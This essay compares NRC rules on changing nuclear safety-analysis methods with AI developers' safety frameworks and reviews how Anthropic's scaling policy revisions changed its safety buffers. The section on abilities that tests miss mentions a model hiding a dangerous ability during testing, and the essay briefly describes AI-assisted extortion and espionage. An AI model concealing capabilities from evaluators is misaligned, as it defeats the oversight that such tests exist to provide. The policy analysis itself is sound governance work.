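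How engineers allow for measurement errors is part of the method, but the size of a particular instrument's error is an input. In one of the NRC's examples, an operator wants to stop allowing for certain instrument errors and use the nominal values instead. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a thermometer reads 550°F and could be wrong by 4 degrees. The existing method adds the possible error to the reading and uses 554°F.

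| Change | Temperature used in the analysis | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 554°F | No review needed |
| Ignore the thermometer's error | 550°F | Change of method, needs approval |
| Install a thermometer with an error of 2 degrees | 552°F | Change of input, other criteria apply |

Using a better thermometer and ignoring the old one's error both lower the temperature in the analysis, which gives the operator more room. But only the better thermometer reduces the real uncertainty about the plant.

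Other cases are less obvious, such as when an operator wants to recalculate how an earthquake would affect its pipes, using a damping value of 2% instead of 0.5%. Damping measures how quickly a shaken object loses energy, so a higher value gives lower stresses. In the extreme case of steady shaking at a simple structure's natural frequency, the movement is inversely proportional to the damping, so quadrupling the damping cuts the movement to a quarter. The effect in a real earthquake is smaller, because the shaking is short and irregular.

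The NRC treats damping as an element of the method, although it describes how pipes behave and so might seem to be an input. The change needs approval because the resulting lower stresses are neither conservative nor essentially the same. If the NRC had already approved another method that used 2% damping, the operator could adopt that method with its complete set of assumptions, but could not use the 2% figure in its old method.

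A similar example concerns the pressure at a pump's inlet. If it is too low, vapour bubbles form and the pump may stop working properly. The safety analysis report shows that the pressure is high enough without counting the raised pressure inside the containment after an accident. The operator now wants to count five pounds of that pressure. This would raise the calculated inlet pressure further above the minimum, so the change needs approval. The extra pressure may well exist in a real accident, but the analysis would now rely on the containment to keep the pumps working.

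The NRC also requires approval when an operator starts using inelastic analysis for electrical cable supports. This analysis allows for metal that bends permanently and would show that the supports could carry more load than the old method showed.

However, an operator can switch to another supplier's method for analysing a reactor disturbance if the NRC has approved that method for the same type of reactor and disturbance, and if the operator follows every restriction on its use. The operator can then use the new method to judge later changes to the plant.

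### A margin given up openly

The NRC sometimes decides that a method it requires is too cautious and amends its regulations to relax it. An amendment published in the Federal Register on 1 June 2000 did this for the analysis of emergency core cooling, which keeps the fuel from overheating if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water.

From 1974, operators using the NRC's prescribed method had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident began. The extra 2% allowed for errors in measuring the power. Operators calculate the power from a heat balance, which depends on the flow of water into the steam generators. Most plants measured this flow from the drop in pressure across a narrowed section of pipe, but new ultrasonic meters could measure it more accurately by timing pulses of sound through the water.

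Before it reduced the margin, the NRC tried to find out why its predecessor had chosen 2%, but it found no clear reason in the record of the original decision. The 1974 rule required the margin to allow for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested that the margin might cover other uncertainties. But an earlier draft had mentioned only instrumentation error, and nobody could tell when or why the wording had changed. The NRC asked the public whether it had missed any other source of uncertainty. Nobody named one, and the agency concluded that the margin covered only errors in measuring power.

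The amendment lets an operator assume less than 102% of licensed power, but never less than 100%, if it shows that the lower figure accounts for the error of its power instruments. The operator can use any suitable technology or analysis but must document the basis for its figure. If it also wants to raise the plant's licensed power, it must apply for a licence amendment and show that its other accident analyses still hold at the higher power.

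An operator that shows its measurements are accurate to 1% can apply to raise its licensed power from 100 units to 101. It can then assume 1% more than that in its analysis, or 102.01 units. The power in the analysis is almost the same as before, but the reactor runs at 1% higher power. *Final Rule* (Travers, 2000), a paper for the NRC's commissioners, reports that the agency allowed a 1% increase of this kind at Comanche Peak Unit 2 in September 1999, after exempting the plant from the old requirement.

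The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that better measurements improved safety because they made a plant less likely to exceed the power in its analysis. The NRC disagreed that safety would necessarily improve, since raising the power might slightly reduce the overall margin of safety. It accepted the reduction because the method contained much larger allowances elsewhere. For example, the method added 20% to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown and assumed the most damaging single equipment failure. Experiments since 1974 suggested that the method overestimated the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. The NRC expected a 1% change in power to alter that temperature by only about 15°F.

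The NRC refused to let operators trade these allowances against each other. The institute wanted an operator whose power measurements were off by more than 2% to be able to offset the excess against caution elsewhere in the method. The NRC called this applying the method "piecemeal". An operator that wanted a more realistic analysis could already use a separate "best-estimate" method, which requires it to address the uncertainties in all the parameters. Otherwise, it had to correct the problem, for example by running the reactor at lower power. Similarly, if a new flow meter breaks down, the operator has to go back to the larger uncertainty of its substitute instrument and may have to reduce power.

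Travers reports that NRC staff regarded the assumed power level as an input, so criterion (viii) would not normally apply to it. But the separate rule on emergency cooling defines an "evaluation model" to include its input values, and operators must report at least once a year any changes that affect the calculated temperature. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to leave the plant's own design values out of these reports, and the NRC refused. An input can therefore be controlled under one rule even if another rule does not treat it as part of the method.

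### How the guidance developed

The NRC delayed the new section 50.59 until 90 days after guidance was ready. The Nuclear Energy Institute rewrote its guide, and the NRC objected to several passages on methods. The institute's director of licensing listed these objections and the industry's responses in a letter to the NRC (Pietrangelo, 1999).

The most serious objection concerned screening, the first check on whether a change needs a full evaluation. Under the draft guide, an operator could skip the evaluation if a change of method did not affect the description in the safety analysis report. The NRC pointed out that these descriptions are generally incomplete. If a report gives only the name of a computer program, an operator could rewrite most of the program without affecting the description.

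In response, the institute decided that if a report identifies the method used for an analysis, the whole method counts as described. The operator can change the method without a full evaluation only within the restrictions that already apply to its use. The NRC also wanted to cover changes to a computer program that a described method depends on, even if the safety analysis report mentions only the method.

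Another correction concerned the phrase "essentially the same". The draft gave examples of changes that would meet this standard, and the NRC worried that operators would assume such changes were always acceptable. It insisted that the standard applied to the results, so operators had to compare the results before and after a change. The institute added an example in which engineers move a program from a mainframe to a workstation. The results of test cases differ by less than 1%, which is within the calculation's margin of error, so the operator does not need approval.

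The institute also deleted a passage that relied on whether a change affected a method's "fundamental assumptions". The NRC had found the term unclear and thought the passage could let operators make unapproved changes that gave less cautious results.

By February 2000 the Nuclear Energy Institute had a final draft of its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), which it expected the NRC to endorse. Under these guidelines, an operator first determines that a change is safe, then screens it and, if necessary, evaluates it against the eight criteria. The NRC has its own guide to the rule, Regulatory Guide 1.187, and published a draft of the fourth revision in 2026.

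### Is the control too loose?

Even with better guidance, small changes of method can add up. Suppose an operator makes ten changes over the years, each within the margin of error, and each lowers the calculated pressure by 1%. The calculated pressure falls from 45 psi to less than 41. The operator compares each new method with the one in the latest version of the safety analysis report, so it may never compare its newest method with the original.

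The NRC worried about a similar build-up of small changes when it drafted the 1999 rule. It proposed that operators report how each change affected safety margins and the likelihood and consequences of accidents. Many commenters called this burdensome, and the NRC dropped the proposal, partly because operators already had to include the effects of their new analyses in the updated safety analysis report.

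The NRC does count small changes together in its emergency cooling rules. Under an alternative set of these rules, which the NRC proposed in 2026, a group of changes and errors would become significant when their effects on the peak cladding temperature added up to more than 50°F. This would apply to accidents up to a certain size of pipe break. The operator would ignore the direction of each effect, so it could not hide a large change in its method behind another that cancelled it out. For example, an increase of 30°F and a decrease of 25°F would count as 55°F, although the temperature had risen by only 5°F.

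An operator can also gain a lot of room at once by switching to an approved method, because the rule then sets no limit on how far the result may move. The NRC has already examined the method and the operator must accept all its restrictions, which reduces the concern. But the review covered the method in general, and the NRC may not have considered how much room switching would free up at a particular plant.

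### The 2026 proposal to relax the control

When the NRC asked for comments on its proposed rule in 1998, five commenters argued that section 50.59 should not cover methods at all, because the limits were already cautious. They wanted operators to be free to use any method that the NRC accepted in its review plan or through other processes. The NRC replied that it needed to control methods because it was relaxing the other criteria. That was a good answer, because a cautious limit gives little protection if an operator can choose a calculation that understates the pressure.

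The NRC now partly agrees with the critics. Computers have become far more powerful since 1999, and engineers have better data and models. Many plants still rely on the methods in their original safety analysis reports, and an operator that wants to use a more accurate method may have to apply for a licence amendment. The NRC thinks this requirement discourages operators from adopting better tools and wastes its staff's time. The Nuclear Energy Institute made a similar complaint about the rule before 1999, when some operators abandoned beneficial changes to avoid the amendment process.

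The proposed rule would change section 50.59 by adding an exception to criterion (viii). An operator could first ask the NRC to approve a programme for checking its calculation methods. The programme would have three parts:

- verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly
- validation, which compares its predictions with real measurements
- uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far its predictions could be wrong

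If a new method passed these checks and met the programme's credibility criteria, the operator could adopt it without further approval, even if its results were less conservative. The operator would have to record its reasons in writing. The checks would be stricter where an error in the method would pose a greater risk. The existing exceptions for conservative results, essentially identical results and approved methods would remain.

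The NRC compares this to a shift in other industries from reviewing each model to reviewing how a company checks its models. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance of this kind in 2023, and the aviation industry is developing a standard. The NRC expects the change to be particularly useful for new types of reactor, which have little operating data at first. Operators could improve their methods as data came in, without a full review each time.

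The drawback is that operators could use the caution in their old methods as room for changes to the plant. Suppose an operator with an approved programme replaces the calculation that gives 45 psi with a more accurate one that gives 38. It gains 7 psi of room below the limit, which it could use for changes to the plant without asking the NRC, provided the changes met the other criteria. The old method's overestimate may have been crude, but it gave some protection against problems nobody had thought of.

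As a safeguard, the NRC would have to approve the programme for each type of calculation separately, because no single general procedure could suit every reactor and method. The amount of caution that remained would therefore depend on the criteria the NRC accepted in each programme. An operator could meet a criterion for accuracy and still have a smaller margin than before.

gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported on 28 October that the NRC had just finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order behind the proposal. That was a different rule, which lets applicants reuse data from government reactor projects. The 1999 version of criterion (viii) was therefore still in force at that point.

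## What carries over from nuclear plants to AI models

The NRC uses separate criteria to protect the limits on a plant's barriers and the methods of evaluation. An AI safety framework has counterparts to both, and to the trip setpoint and the safety analysis report, though some are only roughly similar.

### Matching the parts

| Nuclear plant | AI safety framework | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|
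| Design basis limit | Dangerous capability level | A line to stay below |
| Trip setpoint | Warning threshold | A reading that triggers a response in time |
| Method of evaluation | Test method | A way of working out how close the line is |
| Safety analysis report | Published framework | A baseline for judging changes |

A design basis limit is a number, such as 60 psi, while a dangerous capability level is usually a description of what someone could do with a model. The containment in the earlier example also has a second buffer above its limit, since it does not burst until 120 psi. A dangerous capability level marks the point where severe risk begins, and nobody has measured a similar buffer above it.

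Engineers place a reactor's trip setpoint by working backwards from a limit, to protect a related value in the plant's technical specifications called the safety limit. A developer can place a warning threshold in the same way. But a reactor trips automatically, while an AI warning starts a series of meetings, so the developer has to allow more time for the response. Under the US rule *Technical specifications* (eCFR), an operator whose reactor exceeds a safety limit must shut it down, notify the NRC, record the cause, and wait for the NRC's agreement before restarting. An AI developer whose model passes the dangerous capability level, by contrast, usually decides for itself when to continue.

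Nuclear evaluation methods and AI tests both deal with events that have not happened, since the methods predict the pressure in an accident and the tests stand in for an attack. In both cases, a more favourable method makes the result look safer without changing the plant or the model.

A nuclear plant's safety analysis report contains both limits and analyses, but an AI safety framework normally contains only the levels and the promises. The developer publishes its test results in a separate report on each model, so the framework and model report together are a better match for the safety analysis report than the framework alone. Even together, they can provide an incomplete baseline. Anthropic, for example, declines to specify its evaluations in advance, so its framework describes no test method that the company could depart from.

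The evaluation interval also has a counterpart in nuclear plants, whose technical specifications include requirements for testing, calibration and inspection. An operator therefore normally needs permission to test less often.

### Method or input?

The NRC's distinction between methods and inputs also works for AI tests, where the method is everything the testers choose and the inputs come from the model. The table pairs the elements of a test with the closest items in the NRC's lists, though the matches are approximate.

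| Element of an AI test | Closest nuclear item | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Data correlation | Method |
| Number of attempts per task | Means of data reduction | Method |
| Elicitation effort | Assumption in a computer program | Method |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Factor to account for uncertainty | Method |
| A given model's score | Measured value, such as a flow rate | Input |

The pass mark is the step that turns a score into a verdict about capability, rather than a limit. If a developer raises it from 30% to 45%, a model must score higher to trigger a warning, although neither the model nor the danger has changed. The number of attempts determines how testers reduce many answers to one figure. Elicitation effort reflects an assumption about how hard a real user would try.

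A model's score is an input because it describes the model being tested, much as a measured flow describes a pump. Unlike the flow, the score also depends on how testers elicited the model's capabilities, so a score of 27% means little without a record of their method.

If testers give a model extra software tools to imitate a determined attacker, the tools are part of the test method. If the company builds the same tools into its product, they are part of what it has to test.

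Uncertainty must also be divided, as with the thermometer in the last section. Suppose a model solves 27 of 100 tasks and the pass mark is 30%. The developer compares the pass mark with the upper end of the score's likely range, which the true score has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Change | Figure compared with the 30% pass mark | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34%, so the model triggers the warning | None |
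| Ignore the uncertainty | 27%, no warning | Method |
| Use 1,000 tasks of the same kind, with the same 27% score | 29%, no warning | Input |

Both changes remove the warning, but only the larger test gives the developer better evidence that the model is below the threshold.

### Physics and judgement

Engineers can load steel until it breaks and use the results to calculate the pressure at which a containment building would burst. Nobody can find a dangerous capability level that way, because the level depends on what people would do with the model.

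The wording of developers' cyberattack levels leaves so much to judgement that two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a model had reached one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected these levels in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Amazon's depends on "material uplift" to a "moderately skilled actor", and one of Microsoft's on "meaningful uplift" to someone of low to medium skill. Magic's is more exact, and includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of discovering new software flaws. But it also refers to a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computation having a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

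The dangerous capability level can also change while the framework's text stays the same, because a given capability becomes more dangerous as attackers get better at using models. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. By that November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

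Nuclear safety limits differ from AI thresholds less than it may seem, because they also depend partly on judgement. Engineers can use physics to calculate when a building will burst, but not to decide how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Engineers can at least calculate a plant's risk and compare it with these limits, whereas estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable.

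Under the setpoint standard that the NRC endorses, nuclear engineers who have too few measurements for a statistical estimate must choose a value that bounds the error and document their reasons. An AI developer could similarly set its dangerous capability level at the lowest plausible one and explain the choice.

The comparison with nuclear plants still holds even though AI has no comparable physics, except in one respect. The NRC lets an operator use up all the spare room below a limit because the limit is far from failure. No AI developer can show that its dangerous capability level is far from failure, so the buffer below that level needs its own protection.

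### Fixed plants and growing models

A nuclear plant stays roughly the same unless someone modifies it. An AI developer replaces its best model every few months, which is more like building a new reactor than fitting a new pump. A rule about modifications would therefore be of little use for models, but a developer can apply it to the levels and test methods in its framework, which outlasts many models.

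Capability growth between tests also resembles drift in an instrument between calibrations, though on a very different scale. The instrument in the earlier example could drift by 1% of its range in 24 months, while effective compute growing ninefold a year would increase 81-fold in that time. Unlike drift, which may go in either direction and which technicians can correct at the next calibration, capability growth goes one way and nobody resets it, so a developer has to allow for all of it.

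Under the nuclear rule, a review starts with a proposed change. This doesn't carry over fully to AI models, because faster progress shrinks a buffer even when nobody edits the framework. A developer therefore has to recalculate the buffer regularly and treat faster progress as a change that requires review.

### Who approves the baseline?

The lack of a regulator weakens the comparison more. The NRC reviews a plant's limits and methods when it licenses the plant, and it can refuse later changes. Developers write most AI frameworks themselves and can revise them.

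*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for the companies' own learning than for holding them to account.

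California's SB 53 begins to fill this gap by allowing a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine gives limited protection if the company can weaken the framework first.

Criteria (vii) and (viii) determine when an operator must ask for approval. They do not carry over to a developer that writes its own rules, because it has nobody to ask. An AI company could still adopt the operator's practice of writing an evaluation, and publish one whenever it revised its framework. This would be weaker evidence than a nuclear operator's record, which NRC inspectors can check.

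Nuclear News reports that the NRC's 2026 proposal would relax its control of methods but still require an operator to have an acceptable programme for checking them. AI developers have no equivalent requirement. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should explore setting limits on AI risk, because regulators are the most legitimate bodies to do so.

### Abilities that tests miss

Technicians can find errors in a pressure gauge by checking it against a known pressure. AI testers have no model whose full abilities they know, so they cannot calibrate a test in the same way. A model might also hide a dangerous ability during a test. Stelling and colleagues list this among the reasons AI needs more forward-looking risk management than older industries.

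Nuclear engineers must know how large an error that always goes in the same direction could be before they can fully allow for it. Nobody can put a reliable upper bound on an ability that no test has found, so the NRC's statistical standard for instrument errors does not carry over to hidden abilities. A developer can use the standard for ordinary sampling error, but a low score on an AI test still deserves less trust than a low calculated pressure.

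Controlling the test method therefore matters more. If testers put less effort into elicitation, they will miss more of a model's capabilities, and the lower score will make the model look safer.

### What researchers make of the comparison

Several researchers reject nuclear comparisons altogether. Soon after some industry leaders and scientists likened the threat from AI to nuclear war, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls basing AI policy on the analogy "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology, and warns that the analogy raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models.

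Stopping the spread of weapons has little to do with how an operator modifies a power plant, but the point about general-purpose technology applies to both. A reactor's main hazard is a release of radioactivity, and engineers know in advance which barriers have to hold. A general-purpose model could do harm in ways that its developer's framework doesn't list, and a fixed limit is useful only against dangers that someone has identified. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

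Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts the usual objections to the comparison: AI is software, it develops unusually fast, private companies lead it, and there is no consensus about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. But she argues that the comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings, and that we can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

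Hatz describes the work on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic". Some of it recommends that developers show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. Other work proposes that private auditors check governance and security, while public bodies evaluate the models where safety is critical. The optimism partly reflects her selection, since she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) similarly draw on liability rules from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose better safety documentation for AI.

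The scores from Stelling and colleagues give some idea of which nuclear practices are easiest to borrow. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation they offer is that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need techniques that researchers are still developing. If so, a developer could adopt the NRC's strict approach to recording changes long before it could calculate how far it is from danger as a nuclear engineer would.

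### Fixing the limit and the method separately

A developer that promises an "adequate safety buffer" without defining it risks the kind of dispute that nuclear operators and the NRC had over the "margin of safety". If its model scores 35% against a warning threshold of 30%, the company can decide that dangerous capability begins at a higher score than it had thought, or that the test overstates the model's capability. It can then report that the buffer is still adequate, and nobody outside the company can show otherwise.

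The NRC's solution doesn't require measuring the margin precisely. A framework could define the dangerous capability level as the point at which a beginner with the model's help completes a named laboratory procedure half the time. It could separately fix a test method, with set tasks, five attempts at each, a minimum elicitation effort, a rule for handling uncertainty and a pass mark of 30%. Outsiders could then see whether a company had changed the limit, by redefining the dangerous level, or the method, for example by cutting five attempts to one, and ask why. Either change might be justified. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that companies should state explicitly how much risk they will accept, so that people can see if the standard weakens. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion.

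Outsiders need to judge the danger limit and the test method separately because a stricter limit can hide a weaker method. Suppose a developer lowers the score that indicates danger from 60% to 50%, which looks cautious, but also cuts the number of attempts per task from five to one. A model with an independent 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt would have scored about 41% under the old rules, 19 points below the danger score. Under the new rules it would score about 10%, 40 points below.

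## How revisions have changed buffers since 2023

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than Google DeepMind or OpenAI and gives a reason for almost every change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is the ninth version and contains a log of the earlier ones. Anthropic has also published marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller revisions, but as of May 2026 its website listed none for the two rewrites that changed the buffer the most, in October 2024 and February 2026.

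The October 2024 version altered most of the original design at once.

| Part of the design | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the buffer | Sixfold in effective compute | No figure |
| Growth between tests | Fourfold in effective compute | Fourfold in effective compute |
| Time between tests | Three months | Six months |
| Tests | Set in the policy | Chosen for each assessment |
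| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Effort to match a realistic attacker |
| Autonomous replication | Dangerous capability level | Checkpoint for further tests |

### A buffer without a number

Anthropic said that specific methods go out of date as research advances, and that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It still aspired to set a precise buffer.

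Instead of using the number, staff had to estimate informally how much elicitation might improve before the next round of tests, and how a model would then perform on the same tasks. Anthropic also promised some headroom in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) in case someone stole a model, or customised it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, in the months after a test. Anthropic still had a buffer but no longer stated its size.

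Anthropic was right that the figure was more precise than its tests, as the earlier example with 100 tasks showed, but the figure was also useful for checking the company's work. Because the policy specified a sixfold buffer, Anthropic could admit in its 2024 compliance review that one set of tests did not establish it. Without a number, a reviewer has to decide whether a model was far enough from danger, which makes a failure harder to identify. Anthropic could have kept the target and published a range beside it, which would have shown the uncertainty and still let readers see whether the distance was shrinking.

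The 2025 policy let one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, limit further training when a model was just below a dangerous level. For example, if the officer thought danger might begin at twice the model's effective compute, they could cap the next increase at 1.5-fold instead of the usual fourfold. This could protect a buffer better than a fixed multiple, but the policy left it to the officer's discretion.

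### Six months instead of three

Anthropic found that the three-month deadline led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A fourfold increase in effective compute still required new tests, so the longer deadline mattered mainly for improvements that effective compute did not measure, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning.

Whether this narrowed the buffer depends on how much the extra time improved the tests. Suppose total progress is ninefold a year and improvements after pretraining account for half of it on a logarithmic scale, roughly in line with Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models. Those improvements then amount to 1.3-fold growth in three months, or 1.7-fold in six. The longer interval uses up an extra factor of about 1.3 of the buffer, so it is worthwhile if more careful elicitation removes an error at least that large.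 That seems likely, since leaving out a single elicitation technique can make a test underestimate capability by much more. If progress becomes twice as fast, the extra factor rises to 1.7 and the longer interval is harder to justify.

Anthropic also hoped to finish each round of tests and the resulting decision within about a month. At ninefold yearly growth, a month of growth uses up another factor of 1.2 of the buffer.

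### A written case instead of fixed tests

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model triggered the warning by passing tests that the policy specified. Since October 2024, the company has instead had to argue that a model is "sufficiently far" from each dangerous level. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

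By 2025, Anthropic staff arguing that a model was below the dangerous level had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm and show with strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that a realistic attacker could not bring those skills out, and forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had passed that level.

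The best defence of Anthropic's 2024 rewrite is the rule that puts the burden of proof on the company, which must act when it is unsure and not only when a model passes a test. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period in which its models were not demonstrably close to a dangerous level but it could not rule out the risk. This happened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the company switched on stronger safeguards.

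The rule's weakness is that the company judges its own models. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough from danger, and no numerical limit restricted how much their standard could change. The rule therefore works well while the people applying it are cautious, but if they become less cautious, it gives outsiders little basis for judging their decisions.

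In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It said that keeping the promise would add needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It instead promised to reconsider its whole list of dangerous levels whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This may be a more sensible way to organise the work, but a developer that writes its next tests later has less time to calibrate them on weaker models, and may have no trend to extrapolate when it needs one.

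### How hard to try

The original policy tied elicitation to 1% of compute. Under its replacement, testers were to match the effort they expected from potential attackers. Under the 2025 version, they had to test models without safety training and consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

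The new standard is looser, but it may fit the threat better. One per cent of a $100 million training run is $1 million, and one per cent of a $2 billion run is $20 million. A small terrorist group's resources do not grow with a developer's training costs, so a fixed percentage could require far more effort than such a group could make. It could also require too little if the attacker were a state.

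Testers now have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Anthropic assumed that further improvements to a model would come from techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. A company that assumes a weaker attacker will put less effort into testing, which in nuclear safety would be called a change in the method of evaluation.

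### Where danger begins

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it a checkpoint that led to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed the abilities it had described did not call for the next tier of safeguards.

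In effect, Anthropic turned a dangerous capability level into a warning threshold, or checkpoint. By 2025 this checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it served as an early sign of automated AI research. If replication at that level was not dangerous, Anthropic lost nothing by the change and gained a useful warning. But the current policy has no such checkpoint. Anthropic writes there that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

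Anthropic has also narrowed its capability level for weapons. Its 2025 policy covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers only chemical and biological weapons, and only those with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Both changes make the level harder to reach on paper, but they have had little practical effect so far because Anthropic already applies the safeguards for this level and promises to maintain or improve them.

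In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its higher weapons level "to better track the threat model of concern". The February version covered models that could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version requires only damage comparable to the pandemic's, which makes the level easier to reach. But the model must now be able to replace scarce experts, which is harder than helping significantly. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It is unclear whether the two changes together make the buffer larger or smaller.

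The May revision also set a fixed baseline. Anthropic compares the team's chances with what they would be if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. If it compared each new model with the previous year's, each might seem to add only a little help, and the level counted as dangerous would rise as models improved.

Anthropic has changed its definition of dangerous AI research ability even more often.

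| Version | What counts as reaching the level |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | As before, but the doubling must be in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles for reasons plausibly linked to automation |

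In the July revision, Anthropic clarified what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress, a question that had come up in discussion. To reach the capability level, progress must be twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as both the rate expected without AI tools and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. That is twice the rate expected without the tools, but Anthropic would not count it, because the pace might simply stay constant and the level is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. In this example, reaching the level would take 81-fold growth a year.

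This definition of danger is defensible, but it makes the level harder to reach. A company could depend on AI for most of its research without reaching that level if other factors slowed progress enough.

Another part of the current definition makes a warning come sooner, because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold itself. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the report covers a single model and the filing covers the direction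 of the company's research.

The definition therefore gave Anthropic some warning before any released model clearly had the dangerous ability. But the warning may have been short, since Anthropic had written in the previous version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### The end of the automatic pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed what happens after a warning. Under the 2025 policy, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training of equally or more capable models until it had installed that security. A model able to cause dramatic acceleration in AI progress would have required at least protection against theft by states. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends roughly that standard for the whole industry but itself promises only steps towards it, such as ambitious security research and closer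 monitoring of its own AI development.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when it has strong evidence that all its competitors have adopted strong safety measures. In April 2026 it clarified that it could also choose to pause in other circumstances.

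*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the new policy, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. It says the policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

Anthropic's argument for the 2026 change has some merit, but it has nothing to do with false precision. The 2024 changes removed a number that Anthropic could not measure, whereas the 2026 change removed a promise to pause that it could have kept but no longer thought worth keeping alone. The 2026 change also makes a large buffer more important, because capability now keeps growing while the company prepares its safeguards. If capability grows ninefold a year, a response that takes four months needs roughly twice the buffer it would need with a pause.

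Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which cover the overall risk from its models, including how well the safeguards work, and so give readers more information than a test result alone. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes changes to the policy, including the new definitions of the research and weapons levels. If a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full version.

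The reports come every three to six months, and the policy no longer has a fixed trigger based on effective compute. Since July 2026, each report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, because Anthropic wanted time to write thorough reports without last-minute additions. As a result, a model first used internally just after one report's cut-off date may not appear in a report for almost seven months, unless the company judges that it poses significantly greater risks and publishes a separate analysis. The company may well test such a model much sooner, but the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

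### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the April edition, version 3.1, was still the newest in late September.

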